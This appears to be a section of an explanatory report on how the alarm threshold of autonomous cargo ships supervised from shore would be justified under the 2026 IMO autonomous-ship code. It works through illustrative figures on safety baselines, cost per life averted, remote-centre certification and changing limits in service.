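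Ships that still have officers aboard allow a cheaper test in real traffic. The risk model logs the alarms it would have raised while the officers sail as usual. When an officer overrules the autonomous system, the testers check whether the model had already logged an alarm, and how much earlier. The Marit in the Oslofjord and the Genbu in Japan could supply such records. The test gives a true count of needless alarms, but officers often act early out of habit, so some of their interventions will be unnecessary.

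No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to combine long watches, several thresholds and a record of outcomes. The three-vessel trial at Horten uses real ships on real working days, but its shore supervisor monitors machinery. If Massterly published the log of those alarms, including what the technician did about each one and how long it took, researchers could estimate how much work an alarm creates and what share of alarms people answer, instead of inventing those figures.

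## How a threshold is justified to regulators and owners

Tests can show how many alarms a limit of €625 produces and how many dangers it catches. The owner of an autonomous cargo ship must then convince the flag state (the country that registers the ship), or a classification society acting for it, that those results are good enough. The owner also has a financial reason to get the limit right, because it pays for needless alarms and for at least part of every collision.

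### What the IMO code requires

The code that IMO adopted in May 2026 took effect on 1 July. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) describes it as non-mandatory, so governments do not have to apply it. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Before that, it plans to gather experience with the voluntary one.

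The full text appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The owner, or whoever submits the design, describes the ship and its intended use in a document called the concept of operations, and supports it with a risk assessment. The owner and the flag state then agree on the criteria for judging the ship. Several of the code's provisions affect alarms:

| Subject | What the code asks for |
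|---|---|
| Remote operations centre | A separate certificate for each ship it operates, enough qualified operators, and one responsible master per ship at any time |
| Alerts | One alert per situation where practicable, as few alerts as possible, and enough information to understand the consequences and choose an action |
| Operating limits | A written description of the conditions in which the ship can operate safely, and systems that detect when they are outside their own limits |
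| Fallback | A predefined, testable state that the ship enters when it leaves its operating limits, with a notice to the operators |
| Taking over | "Ample time and sufficient information" for the operator |

The code sets no numerical limit for alarms, such as a maximum probability or expected cost, a number of alarms per hour or a minimum warning in seconds. It uses "ample time" as vaguely as the collision regulations do. The code also forbids fallback states that carry an "intolerable risk", but defines this only as a risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable.

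According to the chapter on alerts, a critical system should trigger an alert when it is about to exceed its limits, not only afterwards. Abnormal situations that concern more than one ship count as alarms, the more urgent grade of alert. Fog over the fjord might therefore require an alarm even if the estimate for each of the six ships stayed below €625.

### Bridge-alert rules and DNV's guideline

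For the basic principles of alerting, the code refers to resolution MSC.302(87), the 2010 IMO standard with four grades of bridge alert. The standard covers how alerts are ranked, presented and acknowledged on the bridge, but it does not set the level of risk that should trigger an alert or a maximum number of alerts per hour. An owner can use it to show that the supervisor will recognise the €625 alarm as urgent, but not that €625 is the right limit.

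DNV, a Norwegian classification society, has a guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships, DNV-CG-0264. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a recommended process for getting new concepts approved, with the aim of making them at least as safe as traditional ships. DNV's 2024 rules add class notations, formal labels on a ship's certificate, for autonomous or remote navigation, engineering, operations and safety. The paper's description includes no numerical limit for alarms, so an owner probably has to argue for one.

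### Comparing the ship with a crewed one

The code's main test is whether the ship reaches the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". To apply it to an alarm, the owner needs to know how often officers on crewed ships fail to deal with a hazard. If an autonomous ship fails to resolve a share f_ship of its crossings, and the supervisor rescues a share s of those, the ship is as safe as a crewed one if

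f_ship × (1 − s) ≤ f_crew,

where f_crew is the share of crossings that officers aboard fail to resolve. The table keeps the assumption that the ship fails in one crossing in a thousand. It uses the invented replay results from the previous section, and assumes that the supervisor resolves every danger for which the alarm gives enough warning.

| Officers aboard fail once in | Share the supervisor must rescue | Highest tested limit that achieves this |
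|---|---|---|
| 1,000 crossings | 0% | No alarm needed |
| 2,000 crossings | 50% | €1,250 |
| 5,000 crossings | 80% | €625 |
| 10,000 crossings | 90% | €300 |
| 100,000 crossings | 99% | None |

The baseline therefore determines the limit, and nobody has a good figure for it. Accident statistics don't provide one. Gezer and colleagues cite EMSA figures showing that 54.2 per cent of the casualties and incidents that European investigators examined between 2015 and 2024 involved at least one human action as an accident event. These figures don't cover the crossings that officers handled well or the accidents they prevented.

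One such rescue took place in a Scandinavian archipelago in 1991. A tanker carrying 20,000 tonnes of gas oil was about to pass a ferry with almost 1,000 people aboard when the tanker's rudder turned the wrong way. The tanker's captain reversed the engine and radioed the ferry. The ferry turned in a full circle, and the ships passed 20 to 30 m apart. Swedish investigators calculated that a delay of 30 to 60 seconds would have made a collision unavoidable. A remote supervisor who needed three minutes to respond would have been too late, so a fair baseline has to include such rescues.

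An owner could measure the baseline by counting how often crewed ships on the same route pass another vessel closer than an agreed distance. Showing that officers fail in fewer than one crossing in 10,000 takes about 30,000 crossings without a failure. At ten crossings per ship in each eight-hour watch, six ships would reach that number in about five and a half months.

The comparison also needs a calibrated risk model. The probabilities in the network by Gezer and colleagues are degrees of belief, so an owner can't compare them with an observed accident rate for crewed ships.

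The owner and the flag state also have to agree on which measure of safety should be equal for crewed and uncrewed ships. An uncrewed ship that collides as often as a crewed one puts fewer people at risk, so it could cause fewer deaths. But it could also cause more pollution, because nobody aboard can fight a fire or stop a leak before a small accident gets worse.

### Reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

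A second approach avoids the baseline. Under the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, the owner has to adopt every safety measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If "grossly" means that the cost may be up to d times the benefit, the cost-based limit k/e becomes

k/(d × e).

For d = 3, an alarm cost of €500 and an averted share of 80 per cent, the limit falls from €625 to about €208. In the invented replay, a limit of €300 already produced 20 needless alarms a day, so €208 would produce more. Although the principle favours caution, a lower limit is not always more cautious. If the extra alarms slowed supervisors so much that they averted only 30 per cent of the loss, the same formula would raise the limit to €556.

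It also gives the flag state a reason to ask why the owner didn't choose another measure, since a slower passage through the fjord, a second supervisor or a better camera might remove more risk for the same money. The owner can defend €625 on this ground only after considering such alternatives.

The principle normally applies to risks between an upper bound, above which they are intolerable, and a lower bound, below which they are negligible. The 2018 revision of IMO's guidelines for formal safety assessment puts the upper bound for a passenger at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year and the lower bound at 1 in a million. The upper bound is little help in setting an alarm threshold. Suppose a collision kills an average of 0.2 of the 200 people on the ferry, so that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. A passenger could then be in a collision every ten years before the risk reached the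 upper bound.

### Putting a price on lives and spills

Formal safety assessment is the IMO's method for weighing new safety rules. Analysts identify hazards, estimate the risks, list ways to reduce them, compare costs with benefits and make recommendations. They judge a safety measure by what it costs to avert one death. The gross figure is the cost of the measure divided by the number of deaths averted. For the net figure, analysts first subtract the cost of the damage the measure prevents. The 2018 revision uses a criterion of US$3 million per death averted, with an allowance for injuries and ill health.

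Applying this to the ferry requires assuming that a dollar equals a euro and that the €50 million disaster consists of ten deaths at €3 million each and €20 million of other damage. One collision in 50 ends this way, which gives the average of 0.2 deaths per collision used above. At a collision probability of 0.0004, close to the alarm limit, an alarm that averts 80 per cent of the loss saves 0.000064 lives on average. The gross cost is €500 / 0.000064, or about €7.8 million per life, so the alarm fails the test on gross cost. It also prevents about €318 of other damage on average, which lowers the net cost to about €2.8 million per life, so it passes on net cost. At the collision probability of 0.002 estimated in the fjord, it passes on both measures.

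The expected cost of a collision depends on the monetary value assigned to a life. The table keeps the cost of an alarm at €500 and the assumed number of deaths in a grounding at zero.

| Price of a life | Average collision | Expected risk cost in the fjord | Collision probability that triggers an alarm | Equivalent limit at the old prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1.5 million | €1,295,000 | €3,050 | 0.00048 | €770 |
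| €3 million | €1,595,000 | €3,650 | 0.00039 | €625 |
| €6 million | €2,195,000 | €4,850 | 0.00028 | €454 |
| €9 million | €2,795,000 | €6,050 | 0.00022 | €357 |

If the ship's software uses the new price, the limit stays at €625 and the estimate rises. If the software keeps the old price, the last column shows how far the limit must move to trigger a collision alarm at the same probability. Doubling the price of a life then lowers the limit by about a quarter, because deaths make up less than half of the assumed cost of a collision.

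Even this may overstate the effect. Most of the €500 probably comes from neglecting the other five ships, whose accidents can also kill people. If €492 of it does, and those accidents have the same mix of costs, doubling the price of a life raises the cost of an alarm to €685 and the limit to about €856. The alarm then still sounds at a collision probability of 0.00039. A flag state should therefore check that the owner has used the same price for a life on both sides of the calculation.

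For oil, one formula in the 2018 guidelines puts the cost of a spill of V tonnes at

US$67,275 × V^0.5893.

By this formula, a spill of 100 tonnes costs about US$1 million and one of 1,000 tonnes about US$3.9 million. A spill would have to reach almost 75,000 tonnes to cost US$50 million, far more than an 80 m cargo ship carries. The €50 million assumed for a disastrous grounding in the fjord is therefore hard to justify by pollution alone. Assuming €5 million instead would reduce the grounding's expected cost from €460 to €235.

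The calculation must also include costs that fall on other people. Suppose insurance left the owner to pay only €200,000 of an average accident. If the owner counted only that share, it would put the expected cost in the fjord at €500, and the ship would not call the supervisor about the ferry. This threshold might suit the owner, but a flag state has no reason to accept it.

IMO designed the method for rules that apply to many ships, so it is better suited to comparing alarm systems than to defending an exact threshold. It does at least require the owner to write down prices that would otherwise be implicit in the choice of threshold.

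### How much credit the supervisor deserves

Each of these arguments depends on the supervisor preventing some accidents. EMSA's assessment method, RBAT, which the IMO code lists among its references for risk assessment, treats the remote operations centre as a possible safeguard. Neurohr and colleagues describe a procedure with five parts and 19 steps, in which analysts consider the worst outcome, the safeguards and how often the ship is exposed to the conditions that make a scenario possible. They also identify when the centre has to step in and what information and equipment it needs to do so.

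RBAT distinguishes active monitoring from passive monitoring. A supervisor who waits for an alarm about one of six ships is presumably monitoring passively. Before crediting such a person, RBAT analysts have to consider human performance, including response time and workload, as well as whether the alarm and the data link work. Neurohr and colleagues mention no pass mark for either response time or workload. In practice, the owner would have to show that the supervisor's maximum response time is shorter than the response deadline in each scenario, even when other ships need help.

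A common objection is that an owner can claim the supervisor would prevent accidents that no realistic alarm would let anyone prevent. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020), written for EMSA, gives good reasons for concern. It considered three identical uncrewed ships supervised by one bridge operator and one engine operator. Industry experts identified hazards in a two-day workshop, and the researchers used these hazards to build a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a collision.

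They found that when a ship fails to detect an object, as might happen with the divers' flag, it raises no alarm, and an operator watching three ships may miss the object too. Even when an alarm sounds, the operator largely relies on the same data as the ship. If the camera shows only glare, a person ashore can't identify the boat behind it. Other failures leave the operator too little time to respond, or the operator misses their alarms among many others.

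The reply is that these cases justify less credit, not none. An owner can calculate the credit scenario by scenario, and give none where the ship would not notice the danger or the supervisor could not respond in time. For the ship in the fjord, the invented replay gave enough warning in 81 per cent of dangers. That warning allowed a timely turn in 80 per cent of cases, and the officers in the Norwegian simulator experiment made the right decision at most 75 per cent of the time. Together these give

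0.81 × 0.80 × 0.75 ≈ 0.49.

The supervisor would prevent about half of the accidents, reducing the risk by a factor of about two. The process industry allows a factor of ten at most. The true share of accidents prevented could be higher, because some alarms come earlier than the minimum and the simulator crossings were unusually difficult. If the share is 49 per cent, the ship would be as safe as a crewed one only if officers on the crewed ship failed at least once in about 2,000 crossings.

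This reply is sound only if the list of scenarios is complete. The dangers that analysts overlook are often the ones the risk model can't detect, so the owner should claim less than the calculation allows. Where the supervisor is not credited with reducing risk, the ship needs a safeguard that works without one. Øie and colleagues recommend several independent types of sensor, defined criteria for when the ship needs help, and a safe state for every critical failure. They also suggest that when one ship has a critical event, the others should enter a safe state automatically, freeing the supervisor to deal with the event.

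### Certifying the centre

A centre needs a certificate for each ship, so the owner of six ships has to show six times that the centre and the ship work together. Neurohr and colleagues point out that existing methods treat the centre as part of the ship, so analysts reassess much the same screens, links and operators for each new pairing of centre and ship. They propose a database of hazards for a generic centre, covering both technical failures and human errors, that companies could reuse.

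The paper starts from a general diagram of the functions that ship and centre perform, sorts possible hazard sources into categories, and considers which methods of analysis would suit each category. The methods include STPA and others that focus on human error, such as THERP, which comes from the nuclear industry and produces numerical error probabilities. The paper presents a concept and does not show that the database would make certification faster or safer.

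For alarms, the database could supply a checklist of questions for every owner, such as what happens if the supervisor is ill, the power fails or two ships call at once. The limit would be harder to reuse, since it depends on how quickly each ship turns, what it might hit and how many other ships the supervisor is watching. An owner who copied €625 from another company would also be relying on that company's costs and response times.

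### Changing a limit in service

The IMO code does not specify who may change an alarm limit, but it requires the owner to review the concept of operations after any change to hardware, software, operations or management. If the original assumptions no longer hold, the owner must repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The code gives the case of adding a second ship to a centre whose operators are approved for one. A seventh ship in the fjord example would therefore be a reason to recalculate the limit, even if the software had not changed. Major software changes may also require a new survey.

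An owner could agree on a range with the flag state in advance, such as €400 to €800, to avoid asking for approval of every small adjustment. During a voyage, the supervisor might be allowed to lower the limit within that range alone but need a second person's consent to raise it. Any limit outside the range would need the flag state's approval. The master has overriding authority under the code and would need a way to depart from the range in an emergency. The system should record who made each change and why, which the Viking Sky's alarm system did not do.

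The code requires ships to keep enough data to reconstruct their operations, including automated decisions, for at least 30 days. That is too short to assess how well the alarm works. At the €625 limit, the six ships would log about 258 needless alarms in that time but only about five justified ones. The company could estimate its rate of needless alarms to within about 12 per cent from one month's log, but five cases are too few to estimate the hit rate usefully.

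This difference creates a bias towards raising the threshold. The false alarms caused by a low threshold appear in the log every month, but the misses caused by a high one are rare. Suppose the company moves from the low threshold to the high one in the earlier comparison, so that misses come every 29 days on average instead of every 116. The first month still has a 36 per cent chance of passing without a miss, and if it does, the company may conclude that the change was safe.

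Before raising a limit, the company should repeat the replay test at the new value. The log should also record each time a supervisor stepped in without an alarm, along with the ship's risk estimate at that moment. If the estimate was just below the limit, a lower limit might have helped. If it was near zero, the risk model failed to detect the danger and needs correcting.

IMO's planned experience-building phase could speed up this data collection if companies shared their logs. Sixty ships would encounter 300 dangerous situations in about six months, while six ships would take almost five years.
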